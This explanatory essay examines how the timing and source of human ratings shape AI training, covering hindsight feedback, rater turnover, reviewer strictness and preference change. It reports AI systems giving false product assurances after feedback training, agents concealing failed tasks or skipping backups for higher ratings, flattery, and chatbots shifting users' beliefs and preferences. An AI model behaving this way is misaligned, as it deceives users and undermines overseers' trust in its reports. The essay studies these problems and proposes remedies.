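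Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report from November 2026, describes how Stanford researchers tested 20 language models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 for 50 weaknesses identified in papers published between late 2022 and late 2025. Nearly half the weaknesses had practically vanished, but three had grown stronger, including the tendency to agree with users.

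These findings don't necessarily conflict, because one company can improve while the wider trend gets worse, and tests of sycophancy measure different things. A model can flatter a user while contradicting them, for example by telling someone who thinks they did something wrong that they did nothing wrong.

Sycophancy also remains more common in some subjects than in others. A 2026 Anthropic study quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic described both subjects as exceptions. Questions in both often have no agreed answer to check against, and in a conversation about a relationship the model is given only one side's account.

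Training a model to disagree more isn't enough, because a model that never changed its mind would resist every kind of pressure but also reject valid corrections. *SycoBench-600* (2026) tests whether assistants give way when a user expresses doubt, appeals to authority or suggests a wrong answer, and whether they accept valid corrections. The seven assistants varied widely, and those willing to change their answers weren't necessarily good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

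The remedies with the best evidence let the agent earn approval honestly. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on whether answers were correct, accuracy improved and the models misled people much less often. Chandna and colleagues improved accuracy by a similar amount by giving both the agent and the reward model the text they needed. In the booking example, showing users the error message would raise the chance of discovery, *q*, to nearly 1, so a false claim would score worse than an honest one. Where the harm appears only later, a developer can delay collecting the rating until then. These remedies don't help much with personal advice, where correctness is hard to define and the user may never recognise the harm.

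Stanford reports that Cheng's team has found ways to modify models so that they flatter people less when giving advice. Even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. This takes almost no effort, but further training on users' ratings may undo its effect. People in the experiments rated flattering answers 9% higher, so a company that removes the flattery should expect lower ratings, at least at first, and has to be willing to accept them.

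## Ratings given once the consequences are known

A shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's AI assistant whether the cheapest one has it. It doesn't. If the assistant says it does, she buys it and gives 5 stars at checkout, but after delivery she would give 1. If the assistant tells the truth, she gives 3 stars because she has to spend more, and then 4 when the more expensive television does what she wanted.

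| Answer | Stars at the till | Stars after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| False assurance | 5 | 1 |
| Honest answer | 3 | 4 |

Suppose the assistant gives each answer half the time and the developer subtracts the average rating as a baseline. If customers rate at the till, the false assurance then gets +1 and the honest answer −1, so training teaches the assistant to lie. If they rate after delivery, the false assurance gets −1.5 and the honest answer +1.5, so training teaches it to be honest.

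Collecting ratings both at the till and after delivery doesn't necessarily help the honest answer. Suppose shoppers give it 3 at the till and 4 after delivery, and give a less honest answer 5 and then 1. If every shopper rates at the till and a share *s* of them rate again after delivery, the honest answer has the higher pooled average only when 3 + 4*s* is greater than 5 + *s*, so more than two-thirds of shoppers must rate again. A developer who wants the later rating to count has to give it more weight or drop the earlier one.

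### Why predicted outcomes invite manipulation

A rating that someone gives after seeing the consequences is called hindsight feedback. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that a rating at the till is really a forecast, and that the agent being rated can influence the forecast. In simplified form, they compare two quantities:

foresight value = Σₛ b(*s*) · U(*s*)

hindsight value = Σₛ P(*s*) · U(*s*)

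Here *s* is a possible state of the world, such as the television having 8K resolution, and U(*s*) is how well things turn out for the user in that state. b(*s*) is how likely the rater thinks *s* is after the conversation. P(*s*) is the probability of *s* according to a world model, which predicts what will happen and isn't given the conversation.

Suppose buying the television is worth +1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. A shopper who thinks the chances are even expects a value of 0. If the assistant's assurance raises her confidence to 95%, she expects 0.9, although the television hasn't changed. If the value is instead calculated with a world model that gives the television a 5% chance of having 8K, it is −0.9 whatever the assistant said, so persuading the shopper no longer raises the rating.

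### Simulating the outcome before the rating

Waiting for real deliveries takes time, and letting people suffer real harm in order to rate it would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated the consequences:

1. A chatbot received the records of three products, each with a price and eight features. The customer couldn't see the features.
2. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, talked to the chatbot and decided what to buy, if anything.
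3. The same larger model simulated the outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's requirement.
4. It then compared the service in two such shops, knowing how each purchase had turned out, and chose the better one.

The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons this way for each of three domains, which were shopping, restaurant recommendations, and advice on online courses. They trained small Llama models with two common methods. PPO (proximal policy optimization) relies on a reward model, while DPO (direct preference optimization) skips the reward model and directly makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

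Each purchase had a true value, measured separately from the ratings. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,860 for a suitable set when the cheapest cost $1,438 scored 0.77.

Training with PPO on immediate feedback produced a shopping assistant with an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average true value was −0.71, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. When PPO used simulated hindsight instead, the true value was 0.18. With DPO, the true value was −0.51 for immediate feedback and 0.18 for simulated hindsight.

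#### The test with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and asked each to shop for a product with a required feature. Half used an assistant trained with DPO on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with DPO on simulated hindsight. Participants chose questions, read answers the assistant had written in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The regret rate was calculated from the returns.

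| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that A/B tested the assistants using only the first rating would have found no meaningful difference between them and might have released the worse one.

The gap in the later ratings is large and hard to attribute to chance. But the shoppers weren't spending their own money, and their "delivery" was a message a few minutes later about the one feature they had been told to want. Real buyers also discover things they didn't know they cared about. The study covered only ten scenarios, so it is better evidence that timing affects ratings than of how large the effect would be in a real shop.

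### Later evidence

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the same group's next study, tested how training on immediate feedback changed what an assistant claimed about the cheapest product. When the product's record didn't mention the required feature, the assistant claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before this training and 84.5% after. When the record showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also estimated the assistant's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that training had mostly weakened the link between its beliefs and its claims, without making it much more confused about the facts.

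That study didn't retest the remedy. Liang and colleagues published *RLHS* at a language-processing conference in July 2026, but no one seems to have independently replicated it by the end of that year.

Two studies of real users partly support the idea that people change their minds. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE that prompts people to rate a chatbot's answer, and to rate it again when a related email arrives. Over two weeks, it recorded 182 conversations by eight people, who gave both ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours apart. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 fell. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then learned that the policy had been repealed.

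This evidence is thin. Of the five measures, only trust changed statistically significantly (p = 0.045), and five independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 23% of the time. A related email also doesn't prove that the person had acted on the answer.

The other study is far larger. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with the chatbot Claude for signs that it might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, says the sample was 1.5 million conversations, of which between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 had severe potential for such distortion. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received more thumbs-up than average. But The Decoder reports that approval fell below average where there were signs that users had acted on Claude's value judgements or suggestions, and some users expressed regret. Users who had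 adopted false beliefs continued to approve, so hindsight corrects a rating only if the rater finds out what went wrong.

### The costs of waiting

#### Missing and misdirected ratings

Later ratings are scarcer. Gebreegziabher and colleagues paid their participants and still got both ratings for only 39% of conversations, well below the two-thirds needed in the shopping example. Cursor likewise expects feedback to become rarer as its coding agent takes on longer tasks.

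The missing ratings also aren't a random sample, because disappointed customers leave. Suppose the assistant claims that a product has a feature when it doesn't know, and is right half the time. Satisfied customers would give 5 stars and disappointed ones 1, for a true average of 3. If 80% of the satisfied customers stay to rate but only 20% of the disappointed ones do, the recorded average is 4.2. That is higher than the 4 stars for an honest answer, so the developer still rewards guessing even after waiting for the outcome.

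Credit assignment gets harder too, because an honest assistant can lose stars for a late delivery van.

#### Luck mistaken for merit

People judge a decision by its result even when the result was a matter of chance. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated a classic experiment with 692 people. Participants read about a man with a heart condition who could have an operation. It would relieve his pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but it killed 8% of patients. Each participant learned whether the man or his doctor had chosen the operation, and whether it had succeeded. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the decision about 1.8 when the operation succeeded. When it failed, they rated the decision 0.45 if the doctor had made it and 0.90 if the patient had. Even participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count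 rated the decision higher after a success.

For common outcomes, knowing the result mostly adds noise to the ratings, and averaging a large number of them removes it. Rare disasters are a bigger problem because the scale's lowest score limits how far one can pull down the average. Suppose a coding agent can skip a slow backup before changing a database. If it does, 999 users in 1,000 are pleased and give 5 stars, while the other user loses their data and can give no less than 1 star. The average is 4.996. If making the backup averages 4.9 because people dislike waiting, training on these ratings teaches the agent to skip it. In this case, a rater who judged the decision by what the agent knew at the time would do better than one who had seen the result.

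#### Ratings of a model that has gone

If a developer updates an agent every five hours, a rating that takes 44 hours to arrive would be nearly nine versions late. The developer can partly correct for this by multiplying the rating's effect by π_new(*a* | *s*) / π_old(*a* | *s*), the new policy's probability for the action divided by the old one's. If the agent's chance of giving a false assurance has fallen from 50% to 5%, an old complaint about a false assurance gets a tenth of its original weight. But no correction can supply ratings for a trick that only the new version has learned.

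Rastogi, Saito and Joachims (2025), in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives*, identify this mismatch between fast actions and slow feedback as a key obstacle to training for long-term goals. Spotify's podcast recommendations show how much it can matter. The company wants to recommend shows that people will still be listening to 60 days later, but by then there are newer shows to recommend. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, used Spotify's data to simulate three approaches:

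- **Using an early substitute.** The system looked only at whether a listener came back the next day. This was a poor guide to the following two months, and the system went on making costly mistakes.
- **Waiting for the full 60 days.** With a fixed set of 200 shows, the system did about as badly as the first approach until day 60, then improved. When a new show replaced an old one every day, it never caught up.
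- **Updating a forecast daily.** The system predicted 60-day listening from whatever had happened so far. With changing shows, it lost less than half as much listening as either alternative, compared with always making the best choice.

Spotify adopted the daily forecasts after a two-month A/B test involving hundreds of millions of users. The method depends on complete histories of older shows to learn what early listening predicts, and without them it did about as badly as waiting. It could also fail if an agent learned to change the early signs. For example, a shopper deceived about a television's resolution won't return it until she notices the problem, so the absence of a return on the first day doesn't show that she is satisfied.

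#### When to ask

Someone also has to choose the date of the later rating. *RLHS* includes a proof that raters' judgements approach those of someone who had seen every consequence as they see further ahead. The remaining error in comparing two policies is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ · *R* / (1 − γ),

where raters see *N* steps into the future, *R* is the range of possible rewards at each step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before. If γ is 0.9 and *R* is 1, the error can be as large as 3.1 after 10 steps but only 0.13 after 40. The proof works because distant consequences count for less. With a steep discount, a flaw that lets an intruder in eight months later would hardly count.

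*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that a later rating depends on what the person values when asked, so choosing when to ask is a value judgement. A new runner might resent a training plan after a week and be grateful for it after a year, and neither date is obviously the right time to ask for a rating.

### What simulation saves and what it gets wrong

Simulating consequences avoids most of the problems with waiting for real ones. Nobody has to be harmed, every conversation gets a rating, and the developer can collect ratings of the current model before replacing it. Simulation can also reduce the effect of luck, because the developer can run the same decision many times and show the rater how often it goes wrong.

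The simulator may be wrong, but Liang and colleagues argue that its errors do limited damage because they don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for distorting them. When they replaced the large world model with the small chatbot's own model, the true value after PPO fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from immediate feedback.

This is a good reply to the worry about persuasion, but an agent can also benefit from an error it didn't cause. Suppose products with unlisted features turn out to have them 60% of the time in the simulator but only 20% of the time in reality. Recommending such a product scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 in simulation and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 in reality. Training would favour the recommendation over advice to buy nothing, which scores 0. The shopping experiment was an easy case because a table of product features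 settled most questions, and no such table exists for advice about a marriage or a career.

The simulated rater can also be wrong. Liang and colleagues compared theirs with 30 people in each of ten scenarios, and it chose the same shop as the majority every time. But a simulated rater that agrees with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten scenarios in about 6% of such tests. The comparison also doesn't measure how well the simulated rater represents people who disagree with the majority.

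Work from late 2026 gives mixed support to simulation. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), an assistant trained with simulated users learned habits that carried over to real ones. But real people answered fewer of the trained assistant's questions, an effect that the simulation's simple model of impatience wasn't designed to capture. *Augur* (2026) tested whether simulating people's reactions to a product or policy change helps a model predict what happened. Across 50 cases with verified outcomes, the gain didn't reach the threshold the researchers set in advance. Simulation helped most when the model could infer little from the decision's title alone.

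Replaying past events is a compromise between waiting for outcomes and simulating them, because the outcomes are real and already known. In *ReLiveGym* (2026), agents work through weeks of past events, and after each replayed day they can receive a record of what they committed to and how it turned out. However, a replay contains only what happened, so it works better for an agent that makes forecasts than for one whose advice would have changed events.

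### Penalties for misconduct discovered later

Sometimes nobody sees the problem at any planned date, and it comes to light by accident or through an audit. Suppose a coding agent fails a task. Admitting this scores 0, while hiding it scores +1 at once. If the chance of later discovery is *q* and the developer then imposes a penalty of *L*, hiding the failure scores

1 − *qL*

on average, so it pays unless *L* is greater than 1/*q*. This is the same problem as the false booking in the previous section, except that the developer can now choose the penalty.

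| Chance of discovery | Penalty needed to break even | Chance that 100 concealments all go undiscovered |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | almost 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 1% | 100 | 37% |

Doubling the penalty and doubling the chance of discovery have quite different effects in training, although they are equivalent on average. When discovery is rare, the agent may collect a long run of rewards for concealment before the first penalty arrives, and concealment may be well established by then. The penalty may also have less effect than its size suggests, because PPO limits how far one update can move the policy, and the normalisation in GRPO can entirely remove the effect of a penalty's size.

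Large penalties are also dangerous when accusations can be false. Suppose auditors catch 10% of concealments but also wrongly accuse the agent in 2% of honest cases. To deter concealment, the penalty then has to exceed 1 / (0.10 − 0.02) = 12.5, and at that level an honest agent loses an average of 0.25 per task. If the agent can avoid such tasks without penalty, training will favour doing so.

Raising the chance of discovery is usually better than raising the penalty. When one customer reports a false assurance, the developer can search the logs for the same claim in other conversations and penalise those too, even though most of those customers gave 5 stars and never knew anything was wrong. If 1% of deceived customers complain but a search finds 60% of the cases, the break-even penalty drops from 100 to about 1.7.

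Neither the size of the penalty nor the chance of discovery matters if the developer never updates the policy on the cases it discovers. A human employee may behave well today for fear of being caught next year, but a penalty changes an agent's weights only when the penalised case enters its training. BITE, for example, records people's second thoughts but doesn't update the chatbots they are rating. The developer can train a successor on the discovered case, but the model that misbehaved will keep behaving the same way for as long as people use it.

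An agent might still behave better if its instructions warn that auditors will check its work, but the warning would have this effect even if nobody ever carried out an audit.

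## Changes in who rates and what they want

An agent's behavior can change even when the developer keeps the scoring and aggregation rules fixed, because the raters and their preferences change. Some raters leave, others join, and those who stay may come to want something different, sometimes because of the agent itself.

### When dissatisfied raters leave

Suppose 50 people who want short answers and 50 who want detailed ones rate the same assistant. The first group happens to send in a few more ratings, so the answers get shorter. People in that group give 5 stars and stay, while those who want detail give 2 stars, and a fifth of them leave each round.

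| | Want short answers | Want detail | Share who want short answers | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50% | 3.5 |
| After one round | 50 | 40 | 56% | 3.7 |
| After two rounds | 50 | 32 | 61% | 3.8 |
| After three rounds | 50 | about 26 | 66% | 4.0 |

The average has risen by half a star although nobody is more satisfied than before. It would still have risen slightly if everyone's rating had dropped by 0.4 stars. In this case, the agent's own behaviour makes some people more likely to rate than others, and each round gives the developer more reason to shorten the answers further.

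New users can stop the decline. If ten people who want detail join each round, they replace the ten who leave and the group stays at 50. If only five join, it shrinks towards 25.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe the size of each group by

users next round = users now × ν(loss) + newcomers,

where ν(loss) is the share who stay, which falls as the system serves them worse. The developer retrains on the data from whoever is left.

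Even groups that start out the same size and equally well served can become unequal. In one of the paper's examples, one group wants a setting at −1, the other wants it at +1, and the developer chooses the average, 0. Each person's loss is the squared distance between the setting and what they want, and a share e^(−loss) of each group stays each round. In this example, a slight lead for one group grows by about 10% a round at first, and the setting eventually moves to what that group wants. The median resists exaggeration, but it does worse here because the setting jumps to one group's preference as soon as that group is larger by one person.

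As a remedy, Hashimoto and colleagues propose training on the cases the system serves worst. Their method ignores every loss below a threshold and squares the excess above it, so people with large losses count most. The developer doesn't need to know which group anyone belongs to.

They tested it on software that suggests the next word as people type. Online workers retyped tweets written in either African-American or Standard American English, then said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using the software. The researchers used 1,000 people's answers to simulate many rounds of users leaving and the software being retrained. With the new method, typical satisfaction for African-American English, the minority dialect, rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would stay rose from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English. Because the departures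 were simulated and the researchers assigned each worker a dialect, the results are evidence about the method more than about how real users behave.

The method gives extra weight to badly served people because their losses are large. Trolls who reverse their labels also produce large losses, so they get extra weight too, which is a weakness when anyone can rate the agent. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can both protect unknown minorities and resist attackers.

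### Leaving for a rival model

People who give up on one assistant often move to another and rate that one instead. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) examine whether this could make competing models diverge politically. They start from an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude, even when participants were paid for accurate answers.

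The researchers then trained two copies of each model on simulated feedback, one from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from an audience that was 90% Republican. On 160 survey questions that neither copy had seen in training, the copies chose different answers 41% of the time for a small Qwen model, 21% for GPT-OSS and 12% for Mistral. In every run, the average difference was in the expected political direction.

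Pooling the feedback largely prevented this. In a test with an even smaller Qwen model, the copies disagreed on 31.9% of questions when each learned only from its own audience, 16.9% when half the feedback came from the whole population, and 3.8% when all of it did. The 3.8% is also roughly how often two copies would disagree by chance.

In a simulation with 5,000 users and four models, small initial differences grew as each model attracted like-minded users and learned from them. Shuffling the feedback between models almost eliminated the effect.

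The experiments used deliberately extreme audiences. The argument also assumes that users notice the differences such training produces and choose models accordingly, which nobody has tested. The experiments do show that a company's choice of whose feedback to pool can matter as much as the feedback itself. A company can fairly easily pool ratings across its own products, but rivals have commercial reasons not to share theirs.

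### A stricter reviewer

Developers who pay their raters have a similar problem when the staff changes. Suppose an agent's true quality rises from 70 to 74, and a new reviewer who scores everything 8 points lower takes over half the work. The average score is then 74 − 4 = 70, which hides the improvement.

Nearly the same thing happened to Zara, an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 recordings of its interviews from March to August 2026, in 14 batches about two weeks apart. Reviewers checked each recording for nine kinds of problem, such as delays, interruptions and frozen video. Reviewer A scored part of every batch. Reviewer B joined on 21 May and scored roughly half of each batch from then on. A third reviewer worked on only one batch.

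The study treats each score as

score = θₜ + γᵣ + noise,

where θₜ is the agent's quality in batch *t* and γᵣ is how generous or strict reviewer *r* is. A and B scored interviews from the same batches, so the difference between their averages within a batch can't come from changes in the agent. B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower. Zhang and Esposito removed this difference and then smoothed the results, giving less weight to the noisier batches.

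The raw scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. After adjustment for differences between reviewers, they rose by 0.102 a month. Reviewer A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, rose by 0.124. Over the whole period, the smoothed measure of quality rose by 0.53 standard deviations. The reviewer's identity predicted an interview's score far better than the interview's date did.

A single correction for strictness would not have worked for every kind of problem. B was 1.40 standard deviations harsher than A about delays but only 0.13 harsher about the structure of the conversation. B also reported critical failures less often than A, 2.0% compared with 5.0%. Reviewers seem to differ most on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long.

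The adjustment can't detect a change in standards that both reviewers share, or correct for changes in the people Zara interviewed. Software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and the share of applicants who came through referrals fell from 79% for jobs posted in April to 44% for those posted in August. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, which is some independent evidence that the improvement was real.

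Zara's developers changed its code, prompts and underlying models, and the study doesn't describe any training on the scores. If they had trained it on the scores with a fixed baseline, the training would have penalized many ordinary interviews once B arrived.

### Raters who change their minds

Even a fixed group of raters can change what it wants over time. Boredom is one cause, and it may have reduced the feedback Cobot received. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a study of a chatbot that coaches people to exercise, found that participants kept exercising but may have lost interest in the chatbot's suggestions. Lower ratings in such a case wouldn't mean the coach had got worse.

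What people want also changes as they learn. Someone asks for a full lesson on spreadsheet formulas, and if the agent's lessons work, a month later they may want only the corrected formula and give another lesson a thumbs-down. An agent that keeps giving lessons because they used to score well is serving a preference this user no longer has.

The agent can also change what people want without teaching them anything. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or with a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After a five-minute conversation, 70.1% of those who talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a human. The shift also occurred among people who had originally wanted a human. In a separate 28-day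 study of 981 people, conducted with OpenAI, daily conversations moved preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal.

The same experiments show how a change in the pool of raters can raise ratings. People rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had chosen an AI, although a language model scored the AI's messages as equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen one. So if people who would rather talk to a human stop using a chatbot, its ratings can rise with no change in what it writes.

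Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,364 people to talk to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot every other day for three weeks, or to use no chatbot. By the end, users of the flattering chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They spent as much time with other people as users of the neutral chatbot did, but were slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale).

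Users of the flattering chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, while their other ratings, such as how good they felt after a session, stayed flat or fell slightly. The chatbot kept no memory between conversations and its instructions didn't change, so the increase probably came from the users. A developer who asked only whether people felt understood would have seen steady progress and missed the lack of improvement in the other ratings.

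Influence can also build up within one conversation. *Who's in Charge?* identified Claude conversations that were likely to distort a user's view of reality. In the most common pattern, the user sought confirmation of a belief, received it and built further beliefs on it. The study was observational, so some of these users might have developed the further beliefs without encouragement.

Not every chatbot keeps its users like this. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) gave some participants a companion chatbot and others word games. In a survey four weeks after the study ended, 14 of 65 people in the chatbot group said they had kept using the chatbot, while 40 of 65 in the word-game group said they had kept playing the games.

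### Which preferences should count?

If an agent can change what its raters want, the developer has to decide whether the agent should serve their earlier, present or later preferences. For example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that and order a burger.

This example comes from Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The usual theory of reinforcement learning has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of them, written

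R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′),

where *s*′ is the situation that follows action *a* in situation *s*. θ stands for whatever in the person's mind affects their judgement, including tastes, beliefs and emotions. The agent's action can change θ as well as the situation, so the same action can have several values, depending on which θ the developer uses.

In another of their examples, an agent can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates this −100 at first, but seeing them once makes him a believer, and he then rates it +100. Suppose the agent acts three times and doing nothing scores 0.

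| Whose judgement counts | Never showing them | Showing them every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 0 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | 0 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 0 | 300 |

**Earlier preferences** protect Bob here, but they also lock people in. If Bob had believed in conspiracy theories from the start, the agent would keep showing them to him and would try to win him back if he began to doubt them. Retraining the reward model from time to time might not help, because a believer would ask for more conspiracy theories. Earlier preferences can even reward the agent for influencing people. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so the agent pushes him to become one, and he turns out to hate it.

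**Present preferences.** Recommender systems that learn from clicks count each click as the person's judgement at that moment. This can reward an agent for making people easier to please. The incentive depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose a misleading headline gets 1 click today but damages trust so much that each later visit averages 0.4 clicks, while honest headlines average 0.7 every visit. The misleading headline gets more clicks on the first visit, but over five visits it leads to 2.6 clicks, compared with 3.5 for honest headlines. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But in Bob's case, influence benefits the agent only if it looks at least three steps ahead, so a longer horizon can remove one bad incentive and create another.

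**Later preferences.** A rating given at the end lets people judge with more experience, but it also rewards any influence that leads them to approve. Hindsight feedback worked for the television shopper because the assistant couldn't change the television, but it is less reliable here because the agent has changed Bob himself.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, and each of them either rewards some undesirable influence or makes the agent too cautious. The most careful one allows a policy π only if

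expected reward of π under R_θ ≥ expected reward of doing nothing under R_θ, for every θ the person could reach.

Every version of the person has to find the policy at least as good as having no help. This requirement protects Bob, but it would also stop a fitness coach from helping someone learn to love running if their present self would hate the process.

Nobody can tell from the numbers which changes are welcome. If the agent had led Bob to like piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, the table could look the same, and many people would welcome the influence. A developer who wants to allow one and prevent the other has to judge which kinds of influence are legitimate, and the ratings don't contain that judgement.

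### Telling the causes apart

A developer who sees ratings rise or fall can find out much of the reason by changing one thing at a time.

| What may have changed | What to compare |
|---|---|
| The agent | Old and new versions' answers to the same test questions, rated by the same people |
| Raters' standards | The same old answers, rated by the same people months apart |
| Who rates | Current raters and a random sample of everyone who has ever used the agent |
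| Preferences, through the agent's influence | Users randomly kept on an older version and users given the new one, all judging the same answers |

A fixed test set holds the questions constant, but it can miss anything its writers didn't think of. While Zara's developers were trying out changes on a test version, the average score for overall impression of its interviews fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, but scores on the nine-part checklist barely moved. Almost all of these ratings came from one reviewer, so a change of reviewers doesn't explain the drop. A general question such as "How good was this?" is therefore worth keeping alongside a detailed checklist.

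To handle changes of staff, Zhang and Esposito recommend a stable panel, in which at least one reviewer scores part of every batch and two reviewers score a share of each. They also recommend that the firm estimate how the reviewers' scoring differs before it reports any trend. The same applies when a language model does the scoring, since a new version of the judge amounts to a new reviewer. Reviewer pay for Zara averaged $7,806 a month, so a company that runs tens of thousands of interviews a week can afford this.

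The developer can check whether the whole panel has become stricter by mixing old recordings in with new ones without telling reviewers which are which. Panel members also change with experience, as users do. *Feedback by Design* predicts that people's feedback habits will shift as they get used to a system, but the study was too short to measure how.

A random sample of users corrects for departures only if it includes people who have left. In the example of short and detailed answers, a survey of the original 100 people after three rounds would give an average of 3.5 stars, not 4.0. Those who left are harder to reach and less willing to reply, so the developer may need to pay them.

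Keeping a randomly chosen group on the old version helps separate the effect of an update from changes in the outside world. If ratings rise from 3.5 to 4.0 among people who get the new version, and from 3.5 to 3.9 among those who keep the old one, most of the rise would have happened without the update. To test whether the new version has changed what people like, the developer can later show both groups the same pairs of answers. If people who have used the new version for three months choose the more flattering answer more often than the other group does, the new version has probably changed their taste. The comparison has to include people who stopped using either version, or their departures will distort it.

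These checks also go out of date. Zara's measured quality moved about as much between recorded updates as across them, and its largest jump, in late May, came seven weeks after the last recorded update. The cause could have been an unrecorded change, a silent update by the company that supplied the model, or a different mix of applicants. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without new ratings, the firm could no longer have told whether a change as large as the one at its biggest update had occurred. The estimate is loose, with a range of 1 to 21 weeks.

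An older version is also an imperfect baseline for measuring the agent's influence on users, because it has influenced its own users too. Ibrahim and colleagues included a comparison group with no chatbot, but a company can't easily do that with people who already use its product every day.
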